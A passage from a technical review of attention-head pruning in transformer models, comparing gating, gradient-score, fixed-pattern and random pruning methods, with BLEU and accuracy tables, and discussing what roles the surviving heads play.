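This comparison is better than Voita and colleagues' in one respect. Because the method resets the weights after each round, the final model doesn't inherit a full round of earlier training. In the nine-head model, the final weights had received 25,000 updates before the reset and 400,000 after it, compared with 475,000 for the full model. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the starting weights probably do matter a little. The method still takes more training overall, because the discarded rounds bring the total to 620,000 updates.

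These results are good, but they are weak evidence that pruning early beats pruning a finished model. The gated models in the comparison come from the failed reproduction, and early pruning was tested on a different language pair or a different kind of model. Voita and colleagues also reported small losses from pruning, and nobody in these studies ran both methods successfully on the same data.

### Gates compared with a fixed number of heads

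A user who wants exactly 30 heads can't set that number with Hard Concrete gates, and can only adjust λ and see how many remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found this very awkward. The number of remaining heads often went up and down as λ rose, instead of falling steadily. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11. They never kept more than 117 heads, however small they made λ.

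Their own method keeps K heads, a number the user sets in advance. Each head has a trainable score. At every training step, the program adds random noise to the scores and favours the K highest. Choosing the top K has no slope either, so the method starts with fractional gates that add up to K and gradually sharpens the choice until K gates are practically 1 and the rest 0. In a run on BERT with K = 12, the choice of heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of training only improved the weights around them.

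Li and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one that trained only the scores of a finished model and one that trained the other weights too. Comparing these versions with the older methods helps separate the effect of choosing heads well from the effect of retraining. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in per cent on mismatched MultiNLI. Only the last two methods retrain the other weights.

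| Heads left of 144 | Gradient score | Fixed K, scores only | Hard Concrete gates | Fixed K, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 60 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| 36 | 70.8 | 76.1 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 79.7 |

With 84 heads left, the method hardly matters, which agrees with Michel and colleagues' finding that BERT can lose about 40% of its heads without retraining. With 24 left, pruning by trained scores gives a result 23 points better than pruning by the gradient score, and retraining the other weights adds another 11 points. So the gradient score underestimates how many heads a finished BERT can lose, and retraining lets it lose many more. Trained scores are not always better, though, as the row for 60 heads shows.

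Hard Concrete gates and the fixed-K method perform about equally well until fewer than 24 heads are left, where the fixed-K method is more accurate. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because Li and colleagues couldn't reach the intended numbers of heads by changing λ and so reopened or closed a few Hard Concrete gates by hand after training. They kept these changes as small as possible, but the other weights had no chance to adapt.

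They also pruned a small German–English translation model with 72 heads. With 68 heads left, Hard Concrete gates scored 34.1 BLEU and the fixed-K method 34.5. The scores fell to 33.4 and 33.7 with 24 heads left, and to 31.3 and 32.7 with eight. So Voita and colleagues' method worked on another language pair when other researchers used it, which makes it seem even more likely that Behnke and Heafield's failure came from their settings.

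The gradient score did so badly on this model that the comparison is hard to trust. BLEU fell to 11.2 with 60 heads left and to 2.3 with 44. Michel and colleagues had removed 40% of the heads from a similar German–English model and kept 85–90% of its BLEU score. Li and colleagues don't mention the step that normalises the gradient score within each layer, and if they skipped it, that could explain the drop in BLEU.

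### Gates in larger language models

Hard Concrete gates have since become common in pruning large language models. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier methods that use them. It notes that people who deploy a model often need a specific size rather than a specific value of λ, so its objective includes a target for the share of components to keep, much like Kim and colleagues' penalty.

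Other researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the gates to find out which heads the existing model relies on, as Michel and colleagues did with masking. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* starts every gate with a high probability of being open and rewards closing heads as long as the loss stays within a set limit. Its gates are exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs, but training computes their gradients as if they were smooth. Louizos and colleagues had rejected this shortcut because it gives biased gradients. *Causal Head Gating* trains gates that can take values between 0 and 1 on Llama 3 models, and uses them to label each head as helpful, harmful or irrelevant for a task.

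## Which kind of attention can spare the fewest heads?

Encoder-decoder attention could spare the fewest heads in most of the translation experiments. It tolerated pruning least when Michel and colleagues removed heads from a trained model, and it kept the most heads in six of the seven models in which Voita and colleagues used gates to prune all three kinds of attention. The kinds are easy to compare because each started with the same number of heads, 96 in the first study and 48 in the second.

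### Pruning one kind at a time

Michel and colleagues repeated their joint pruning on the English–French model, but removed heads from only one kind of attention at a time. They again used the gradient score and did no retraining.

Encoder-decoder attention was much more sensitive to pruning than self-attention. Translations collapsed once more than 60% of its heads were removed (leaving fewer than about 38 of 96), whereas the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention (about 19 of 96).

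A score of 30 is still about 6 BLEU points below the intact model's. Removing 115 heads spread across all three kinds of attention lowered the score by only about 3 points. Removing 77 heads from one kind of self-attention lowered it by twice as much, so self-attention matters considerably to translation quality.

The collapse may come mainly from one or two layers. Reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to its best head had lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, while doing the same to any of the first four had lowered it very little. Ranking heads by the normalised gradient score doesn't prevent the last layer's heads from being pruned. A procedure that spared that layer might have removed many more encoder-decoder heads safely, but the paper doesn't report one.

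With lighter pruning, the difference between the kinds of attention is hard to see. In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) pruned a model that translates five languages into English and has 96 encoder self-attention heads and 48 encoder-decoder heads. Their most thorough method masks each remaining head in turn, translates a set of sentences, removes the head whose absence hurts translation least, and repeats. This takes 4,656 rounds of translation for the encoder alone, but it tests each head with the earlier ones already removed. Removing about 30% of the heads of either kind, without retraining, lowered BLEU only slightly.

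### Where the gates left heads

Voita and colleagues penalized every open gate equally, regardless of the head's kind of attention. Training therefore tends to keep heads where they reduce the translation loss most, given that the other weights can adapt. The table shows how many heads were left in each kind.

| Data | Total | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Encoder-decoder attention |
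|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| WMT | 75 | 14 | 31 | 30 |
| | 58 | 12 | 21 | 25 |
| | 36 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| | 26 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Subtitles | 104 | 27 | 31 | 46 |
| | 61 | 13 | 17 | 31 |
| | 28 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

Encoder self-attention lost the most heads in every model. The least pruned subtitle model had lost 21 encoder self-attention heads but only two encoder-decoder heads.

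The number of heads decoder self-attention can spare depends on the data. On WMT it kept nearly as many heads as encoder-decoder attention, while on subtitles it was closer to encoder self-attention. Voita and colleagues connect this with sentence length, which averages 24 tokens on WMT and 8 in the subtitles. They describe decoder self-attention as mainly a language model for the target side, which helps predict the next word from the words already written. If a translation is about as long as its source, the decoder has on average about 12 earlier tokens to attend to on WMT and only about 4 in the subtitles.

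That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in size and type of text, and each row apparently comes from a single run. The difference also nearly disappears under heavy pruning, when decoder self-attention has 9 of the 26 remaining heads on WMT and 9 of the 28 on subtitles.

The encoder's heads may be less dispensable than they look here. Voita and colleagues don't mention freezing the decoder this time, so the decoder could have taken over some of the encoder's work.

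### One path from the source, or many heads?

A translation model depends heavily on encoder-decoder attention, presumably because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Masking all of these heads would make the model write the same "translation" for every input.

Removing all self-attention is less drastic. Without it, the encoder still passes on a vector for each source word, though none contains information about the other words. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) reports that an English–Romanian model with no self-attention in either the encoder or the decoder scored 27.0 BLEU, against 33.0 for a normal transformer.

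But this argument only shows that the model needs some encoder-decoder attention, since even one head connects the source to the translation. Michel and colleagues also claim that encoder-decoder attention depends much more on having multiple heads than self-attention does. This is true of their trained model, at least in the last layer, where no single head could replace all sixteen.

Translation itself may not require so many encoder-decoder heads. Voita et al.'s smallest WMT model had 12, an average of two per layer, and scored 0.7 BLEU below the full model even though it had also lost most of its self-attention heads. You et al. used a model with only one learned encoder-decoder head and fixed patterns in place of learned self-attention, and report losses of about 1 to 3 BLEU. So the trained English–French model probably needs many of these heads because training happened to spread their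 function across them.

### Lower and upper decoder layers

When Voita and colleagues pruned heads from a six-layer decoder, the self-attention heads that survived were mostly in the lower layers and the surviving encoder-decoder heads were mostly in the higher ones, on both datasets. They infer that the lower layers mostly model the target language, while the higher layers mostly bring in the source sentence.

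Behnke and Heafield found a similar pattern with a different method and language pair. They pruned a Turkish–English model to 40 heads by confidence, which lowered its score by 0.1 BLEU. The table shows how many of the original eight heads were left in each layer.

| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
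| Encoder-decoder attention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Decoder self-attention | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The first decoder layer has no access to the source, and the top four have no self-attention. Behnke and Heafield conclude that the decoder needs self-attention only in its first layer. This model nearly fits that conclusion, but it still has one self-attention head in the second layer. The first model without that head had 32 heads in total and lost 0.6 BLEU, although the removal of seven other heads in the same round may explain the extra loss.

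One layer of self-attention could be enough because the residual connections carry its results to the later layers. Those layers can use the information the first layer collected about earlier words without collecting it again.

The decoder seems to need self-attention in at least one layer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, left it out of all six layers, so the decoder had direct access only to the latest word of its own translation. BLEU fell from 27.45 to 22.76 for English–German and from 40.39 to 37.56 for English–French.

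Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, took trained models and, without retraining them, zeroed one whole block at a time, such as all the self-attention in one decoder layer. Decoder self-attention was the least important kind of block, and encoder-decoder attention mattered more in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because removing one self-attention layer leaves the other five in place. Wang and Tu found the same pattern with three random seeds, a 12-layer model and a wider model, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

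"Language modelling" is probably too narrow a description of the lower layers, though. Yang and colleagues compared each layer's encoder-decoder attention with word pairs that people had marked as translations. The lower layers attended to many different source words but matched them poorly with the words being written. The higher layers, especially the fifth, matched them much better. So the lower layers also gather context from the source, even if Behnke and Heafield's model could do without this in its first layer.

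Decoder self-attention also helps with the matching, since a decoder has to keep track of what it has already translated to find the next source word. When Yang and colleagues removed decoder self-attention, the alignment error rate for English–German, which is 0 for perfect matches, rose from 0.37 to 0.54.

### Results that give a different order

Behnke and Heafield's model kept 23 encoder self-attention heads and 10 encoder-decoder heads, which suggests that encoder self-attention can spare the fewest. Voita and colleagues found the reverse order. However, Behnke and Heafield's counts depend on confidence, which doesn't directly measure how much a model uses a head. In the multilingual model, confidence was the best of three quick measures for choosing encoder heads, but for encoder-decoder heads it was worse than coverage, which is based on the total attention each source word receives.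 I would therefore read the counts as evidence that a model can do without the removed heads, not as a ranking of which kind of attention it needs most.

The order is different again in speech recognition. In *Pruning as Regularization*, Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025) pruned Whisper-small, an encoder-decoder model. They zeroed the smallest individual weights instead of whole heads, without retraining. Zeroing 60% of the weights in encoder self-attention raised the word error rate from 11.6% to 19.7%, while doing the same in decoder self-attention lowered it to 10.2%. Audio may need more processing in the encoder than text does, but the different pruning method could also matter.

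The ranking of the kinds of attention is even less clear when models are retrained after pruning. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) retrained pruned translation models and found that no kind of attention was consistently the most harmful to prune.

### Why the ranking doesn't carry over to BERT or language models

The comparison can't be repeated in BERT, which has no encoder-decoder attention. BERT's heads also aren't equivalent to the translation encoder's, so we can't conclude that they are the easiest to remove. A translation encoder is followed by a decoder that can look at every source word again, while BERT has only a small classifier after its last layer. On MultiNLI, self-attention is the only way for information from one sentence to reach the other, and in that respect it resembles encoder-decoder attention.

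Most current language models are decoder-only, with a single stack in which each token attends to itself and the tokens before it. When such a model translates, the source sentence is part of the prompt, so self-attention has to cover the source, the instructions and the translation so far. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some heads that attend mainly to source words and others that attend to cues such as the name of a language or a colon. Heads may therefore still specialise in different parts of the task, even though they are all self-attention heads.

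*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which presents a live speech-translation system built on Google's Gemma model, selects the eight heads that best match words across languages. In a small diagnostic test, even these heads gave only about 17% of their attention to the source sentence and 81% to other parts of the prompt. They are mostly in the later layers, much like the encoder-decoder heads that survived pruning in the older models.

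In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter most to translation in several decoder-only models. They gave a model misleading examples, such as translations into a mixture of languages, then replaced one head's output with its average output under correct examples and measured how much more probable the right next word became. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, made much difference. The heads that helped the model choose the right language were mostly different from those that helped it preserve the meaning. Zeroing the selected heads harmed translation more than zeroing random ones, but this doesn't mean that the other 99% can be pruned.

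## What do the surviving heads do?

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues tried to work out what the encoder's heads did. They ranked the heads of trained models by how much each contributed to the translation and examined which tokens the top-ranked heads attended to. They described three roles: attending to a neighbouring token, a grammatically related token, or the rarest token in the sentence. They could then check which roles survived pruning.

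### Tracing a prediction back to the heads

The ranking came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first designed to show how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision. At each step of a translation, it takes the score of the word that the model favours most and divides it among the numbers that led to it. It works backwards one layer at a time, and the total stays the same in every layer:

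score of the predicted word = sum of relevances in layer l + 1 = sum of relevances in layer l

Most numbers in a transformer are weighted sums of earlier numbers. The method divides the relevance of each sum among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed.

In the toy layer for *the dog barks*, the attention output was (1, 3), the sum of (2, 1) from head 1 and (−1, 2) from head 2. Suppose the two output numbers have relevances of 0.4 and 0.6. Head 1 contributed 2 to the first number, which came to 1, so it receives 200% of the 0.4, and head 2 receives −100%. Head 1 contributed 1 of the 3 in the second number, so it receives a third of the 0.6, and head 2 receives two thirds. Head 1 ends up with 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and head 2 with −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, which preserves the total of 1.

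Head 2 has no relevance here, yet masking it would change the output from (1, 3) to (2, 1), so low relevance doesn't prove that the model can do without a head. Voita and colleagues' version also ignores non-linear functions, such as the step in the feed-forward network that sets negative numbers to zero.

A head's relevance is the sum over all its numbers, divided by its layer's total and averaged over every word the model generated for a set of development sentences. It can be used to rank heads within a layer but not across layers. In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest.

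Voita and colleagues also measured each head's confidence, defined as the average of its largest attention weight, excluding weights on the end-of-sentence marker. Heads with high confidence mostly had high relevance too. The one clear exception was the rare-word head in the first layer, which was important but had low confidence.

### Positional heads

A head counts as positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or the next token. In models translating from English into Russian, German and French, these heads were mostly the same as the most confident and most relevant ones.

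Their average largest weight was above 0.8 in every case, so the label describes most of what such a head attends to. This is not true of every label based on the largest weight.

### Syntactic heads

To find heads that follow grammar, Voita and colleagues ran a parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations, on many sentences the models had not been trained on. They tested four relations, each in both directions. For each head, they counted how often, for example, a verb's largest attention weight fell on its object, or an object's largest weight fell on its verb.

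Grammatically related words often stand in a typical position relative to each other, so a head could score well without following grammar. The baseline for each relation is therefore a rule that always picks its most common relative position. A head counts as syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than this baseline. For each relation, the table shows the accuracy of the best head in the English–Russian models, followed by the baseline, both in per cent.

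| From → to | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence is strongest for the link between verbs and their objects. On WMT, one head found a verb's object 78% of the time, while always picking the word at the best fixed distance from the verb was right 41% of the time. The distance between a verb and its object varies, so this head must respond to something about the words themselves.

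The 74% result for nouns and adjectives is much weaker evidence that a head tracks grammar than the 78% result. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so always choosing the previous token already gives 72%. A positional head could do nearly as well without any information about grammar.

The 10% threshold could mean ten percentage points above the baseline, which nine of the 16 results in the table meet, or a tenth more than the baseline, which 12 meet. The additional three all concern adverbs.

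A head can also pass the threshold and still be unreliable. The best WMT head for finding a verb's subject qualifies with 45% accuracy, so its largest attention weight falls on another token more than half the time.

On subtitles, the best head for this relation reached 77%. Voita and colleagues suspect that grammatical person is the reason. Russian verbs change form with the person of the subject. In the WMT data, 91% of subjects are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, so finding the subject is more useful for choosing the right verb form in subtitles. Shorter sentences may also help, because they contain fewer wrong tokens to attend to. Comparing the three target languages did not settle how much the target language's grammar matters.

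### The rare-word head

In all four models, one first-layer head had much higher relevance than any other head in that layer, and it attended to infrequent tokens. Voita and colleagues measured this in the subtitle model using sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common. The head's largest weight fell on the rarest token in the sentence 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. For the WMT models, they report only that it fell on one of the two rarest more than half the time.

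This pattern is far too strong to be chance. The figures come without a baseline, but sentence length gives a rough one. Subtitles average 8 tokens, so a random choice would hit the rarest token about 12% of the time and one of the two rarest about 25% of the time. In a WMT sentence of 24 tokens, it would hit one of the two rarest about 8% of the time.

The head's purpose is less clear. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a blog post on the study, suggests that rare words may reveal a lot about a sentence's topic. That could help the encoder choose between meanings of an ambiguous word, but Voita and colleagues did not test this idea. Because the head has low confidence, much of its attention also goes to tokens its label does not cover.

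### Which roles survived

Voita and colleagues tracked these roles as they pruned the subtitle model's encoder using gates. With 17 of the 48 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every role they had identified, including the rare-word role.

This is some evidence that the roles matter, but a role shared by several heads is more likely to survive by chance. If pruning had kept 17 heads at random, a role with three heads would have kept at least one of them 74% of the time, compared with 35% for a role with a single head. There seems to have been only one rare-word head, so the probability of keeping every role by chance was at most about 35%.

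When fewer than 17 heads were left, some roles moved to other heads. Heads that had been positional began to track grammatical relations as well, and some heads tracked more than one relation.

One head can do several of these jobs because its attention depends on which token it is updating. For example, it can attend from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects. A head can also be both positional and syntactic, because the positional label allows exceptions for one token in ten, and verbs with a direct object may well be rarer than that.

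That roles moved between heads supports the idea that the encoder benefits from these kinds of attention, since training rebuilt them with fewer heads. But it weakens the idea that particular heads are indispensable, because a head that performs a role after pruning may have done something else before.

Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned, specifically naming only the positional and syntactic heads. The rare-word head was still present when 17 heads were left, but the case for it is weaker, even though it had the highest relevance in its layer. They charted the heads' roles only for the subtitle model, so it is uncertain whether those roles would survive in the same way on longer sentences.

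### How far to trust the labels

Like the attention grids from BERT, a label such as "verb to object" describes where a head attends, not what information it passes on. A head that attends to the object's position may not even receive information about the object, because by the fifth layer the vector at that position has taken in information from many other tokens. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* points out that the labels rest on the unstated assumption that residual connections keep each word's information mostly in its own position. This assumption is safer for the first layer than for later ones.

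The roles researchers test for also affect which heads appear specialised. Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly among heads with high relevance, so they were more likely to notice what those heads had in common. They tested only four grammatical relations, so a head that connected prepositions to nouns, or pronouns to the people they refer to, would have looked unspecialised.

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) list further types, including heads that join the pieces of a split word and heads that attend to the question mark at the end of a question. They also criticise how researchers label heads. Each study uses its own scores and thresholds, and Voita and colleagues use one kind of test for positional heads and another for syntactic ones.

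Pande and colleagues propose a single score for all roles in BERT. The score is a head's average attention to the tokens that a role predicts, divided by its average attention to all tokens. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the average weight is 0.05, so a head that gives a weight of 0.2 to the one token the role predicts has a score of 4. They test whether the head's mean score across many inputs is significantly above a threshold. One head had an average above 3 but failed the test because its scores varied widely between inputs.

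That problem affects Voita and colleagues less because they count how often a head finds the right token, so no single sentence can contribute an extreme score. An arbitrary threshold is harder to avoid. Pande and colleagues admit that theirs is still subjective, although it means the same thing for every role.

### Encoders with fixed attention

If an encoder mostly needs attention to nearby tokens, it should work with hand-written positional patterns. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested this in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* by training models with such patterns from the start.

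"Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation" fixes the attention weights of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three heads put all their weight on a single token, which is the current token for one head, the previous token for another and the next token for the third. Two heads cover the more distant context, one to the left and one to the right. The other two cover the whole sentence, one with more weight towards the start and one with more towards the end. The weights in these last four heads follow a cubic rule. For the fifth token of a sentence, for example, the left-context head covers the first three tokens and gives them weights of 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36.

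The models still learned the values and output matrices of these heads, as well as the eighth head in each layer and all attention in the decoder. In a further experiment, Raganato and colleagues also fixed the eighth head by pointing it at the last token. The table shows BLEU scores for encoders with different kinds of heads in each layer.

| Training pairs | Direction | 8 learned | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed | Only 1 head, learned |
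|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133,000 | English–Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese–English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |
| 2.9 million | English–German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
| 2.9 million | German–English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
| 11.5 million | English–German | 26.75 | 26.52 | – | 26.26 |
| 11.5 million | German–English | 34.10 | 33.50 | – | 32.91 |

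With 2.9 million training pairs, fixing the attention patterns of seven heads lowered the score by about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With 133,000 pairs, it raised the score by up to 3 points. Raganato and colleagues had expected this gain because a model trained on little data may not learn even simple patterns. Models with one learned head and no fixed heads scored lower than models with both in every comparison.

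In the encoder with eight fixed heads, attention depends only on position, so none of the heads can follow grammar or pick out rare words. This encoder still scored within half a point of the fully learned one on German and well above it on Vietnamese. Translation of this quality evidently doesn't require syntactic or rare-word heads in the encoder.

To see which patterns the models used, Raganato and colleagues masked one pattern at a time in all six encoder layers of a trained model, without retraining. They tested models with the usual six decoder layers and models with only one. The table shows the changes in BLEU for the three most important patterns and the learned head.

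| Masked head | English–German, 1 decoder layer | English–German, 6 | German–English, 1 | German–English, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −5.72 | −3.05 | −5.21 | −3.26 |
| Next token | −1.80 | −2.08 | −1.98 | −1.36 |
| Earlier context | −4.73 | −1.42 | −5.20 | −2.85 |
| Learned head | −2.22 | −0.58 | −4.05 | −0.78 |

Attention to the previous token mattered most, which fits the prominence of positional heads in the earlier study. Masking the current-token head made almost no difference, presumably because the residual connection already carries that token's vector.

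The learned head mattered much more when the decoder had only one layer. A deeper decoder can apparently make up for some of what the encoder fails to do. The effect also depends on training. In the last column, masking the learned head in a finished model lowered the score by 0.78, whereas training a model with a fixed head in its place lowered it by only 0.05.

The learned head seems to help with word meaning. Raganato and colleagues tested whether German–English models preferred the correct translation of an ambiguous word to a wrong one. With one decoder layer, accuracy on one of their two test sets was 80.4% for the learned encoder, 79.3% with seven fixed heads and one learned head, and 76.1% after they masked that learned head. With six decoder layers, the figures were 83.1%, 83.4% and 81.6%.

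### Fixing attention in the decoder too

Weiqiu You and colleagues went further by using fixed self-attention weights in both the encoder and the decoder. Each head's weights form a bell curve centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. The token at the centre receives a weight of about 0.40, the tokens on either side 0.24 each, and those two places away 0.05 each.

They then fixed encoder-decoder attention. This is harder because the source position to attend to has to be estimated. They used the average ratio of source length to target length, so if source sentences were typically 10% longer, the tenth word of the translation would attend to the area around the eleventh source token. In a final version, they fixed all self-attention and kept a single learned encoder-decoder head in the last decoder layer.

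| Language pair | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned encoder-decoder head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (WMT) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Fixing the self-attention weights lowered scores by 0.1 to 1.2 points on these pairs, whereas removing self-attention had lowered the English–Romanian model's score by 6 points. So the model needs information from neighbouring words, but hardly needs to learn how much weight to give each of them.

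Fixing encoder-decoder attention by position, however, lowered scores by a further 3.5 to 10.1 points, and the loss grew with sentence length. Position is bound to be a poor guide when two languages order their words differently. A single learned head recovered part of the loss in every case. When You and colleagues added more learned heads, spreading them across layers helped more than putting them all in one layer.

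Other parts of the model seem to make up for the fixed self-attention. In versions with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward networks lowered the score by 1.8 points when self-attention was learned and by 3.2 when it was fixed. A model with fixed heads can therefore score well even if those heads don't do everything the learned ones did.

Both groups tested grammar more directly, using the same English–German examples to check whether a model preferred a verb that agreed with its subject. The accuracy of You et al.'s model fell from 87.5% to 85.8% with fixed self-attention, and the gap grew with the distance between subject and verb. Raganato et al. found no difference in their models with six decoder layers, even after masking the learned encoder head.

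The discrepancy may arise because Raganato and colleagues left decoder self-attention learned, while You and colleagues fixed it. When the decoder generates a German verb, the subject is usually already in the translation, and a learned decoder head can attend to it there. If this explanation is right, the decoder can also do what the syntactic heads in an ordinary encoder do.

These experiments don't contradict the pruning result, because they involve models that never had syntactic heads. An encoder that has learned such heads may come to depend on them, so that they remain when other heads are pruned. The fixed encoders also had as many heads as the ordinary ones, so the experiments show that simple heads are enough for translation, but not that a small number of them would be enough.

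### Naming the survivors in a language model

Researchers now use similar methods to find the parts of a language model that perform one narrow task. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.2-1B, which has 512 heads in 16 layers. The prompts mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describe Kristi giving something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with *Juana*, not *Kristi*.

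They trained the same kind of random gates as Voita and colleagues but left the model's own weights unchanged. They also put gates on neurons and on whole blocks of layers. A closed gate replaces a head's output with the output the head produces for an altered prompt with a different correct answer, rather than setting it to zero.

Only 58 heads kept their normal output, mostly in layers 8 to 11 and in the last two layers (14 and 15, counting from 0). The selection was much the same for five random initialisations of the gates. However, the model may need other heads to do the task as well. If a head produces the same output for both prompts, its gate can close without affecting the result, even if the model needs that output.

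Haider and colleagues labeled the surviving heads using two measurements. The first was how much attention each head gave to the two names when the model was about to answer. The second was direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct name relative to the repeated one. Unlike the labels from 2019, this takes account of a head's output.

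Most of the surviving heads in the last two layers attended to the correct name, and several of them raised its score. But Haider and colleagues also report heads that attended to the correct name and lowered its score, so attention alone doesn't show which effect a head has.

Some of the new labels are doubtful too. Heads 6 and 13 in layer 15 are described as attending to the repeated name in one part of the analysis and to the correct name in another. Haider and colleagues also say that heads suppress the repeated name if they attend to it and have a negative attribution. But the attribution is the effect on the correct name minus the effect on the repeated one, so suppressing the repeated name should make it positive. These heads more likely promote the wrong answer.

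Direct attribution is most useful for the last layer, where a head can affect the answer only through the output of its own layer. Heads in layers 8 to 11 can also affect the answer by changing what later heads attend to, which direct attribution doesn't measure. The roles of the surviving heads in these layers are therefore harder to identify.

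## Does it matter which heads are kept?

If a model gets no further training after pruning, the choice of heads matters a great deal. But if training continues, choosing heads at random can work about as well as choosing them carefully, until more than half have been removed. This casts some doubt on the best-known claim about pruned heads, which Voita and colleagues put in their subtitle, "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned".

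Their evidence was that heads with a recognisable role were the last to go, which they took as direct confirmation that these heads are important. Getting from there to "heavy lifting" takes three claims:

- Specialised heads survive pruning more often than other heads do.
- A head survives because the model can't do its work as well without it.
- That work is what the head's label describes, such as finding a verb's object.

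### Are the survivors unusually specialised?

The heads that survive pruning can be unusually specialised only if many of the other heads are not. Pande and colleagues tested every head in BERT for each of several roles and found very few heads without any role. The roles also overlap, and on average across four tasks, 71% of the syntactic heads also counted as local, meaning that they attend to nearby tokens. When tests are this easy to pass, almost any set of surviving heads would look specialised.

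Voita and colleagues tested for fewer roles and left some heads unlabelled, so which heads survive pruning is more informative in their models. They charted the roles of the remaining heads but didn't compare how often labelled and unlabelled heads survived.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell which role matters. Khapra (2020), in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, reports that more heads are biased towards nearby tokens than towards grammatically related ones. Models with some heads restricted to nearby tokens scored about as well as ordinary models on four GLUE tasks and two translation tasks. A head labelled syntactic may therefore survive pruning because it attends to neighbouring words.

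### Removing heads at random

Budhraja and colleagues tested whether a model needs particular heads by choosing which ones to remove at random rather than by importance. They trained transformer-base models to translate English into Russian and German, with 2.5 million sentence pairs for each language, then zeroed the chosen heads and trained the remaining weights for 30 more epochs. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over three random choices of heads, with the change from the intact model.

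| Heads removed | Heads left (approx.) | English–Russian | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 25% | 108 | 29.59 (+0.50) | 28.19 (+0.24) |
| 50% | 72 | 29.38 (+0.29) | 28.02 (+0.07) |
| 60% | 58 | 28.94 (−0.15) | 27.88 (−0.07) |
| 75% | 36 | 28.22 (−0.87) | 27.49 (−0.46) |
| 87% | 18 | 27.47 (−1.62) | 26.92 (−1.03) |

The last row leaves one random head in each of the 18 attention layers. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in a single layer, without retraining, the model lost 13.56 BLEU. Further training evidently recovers most of this kind of loss, whichever heads are kept.

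The 0.50 BLEU gain from removing a quarter of the heads looks suspicious. Scores varied by only about 0.2 BLEU (one standard deviation) between random choices of heads, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the gain. Thirty more epochs of training could explain it, and Budhraja and colleagues don't mention giving the intact model the same extra training.

If the model with 108 heads is the fairer baseline, the loss from removing 60% of the heads rises from 0.15 to 0.65 BLEU for Russian and from 0.07 to 0.31 for German. With one head per layer, the losses become 2.12 for Russian and 1.27 for German. These losses are still modest for models without most of their heads, but the published figures probably understate how much random pruning hurts translation quality.

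### Random heads compared with gated heads

Voita and colleagues' WMT models had the same size, language pair and amount of training data, which allows a rough comparison between heads kept by the gates and heads kept at random. Each figure is the change in BLEU from that group's own full model.

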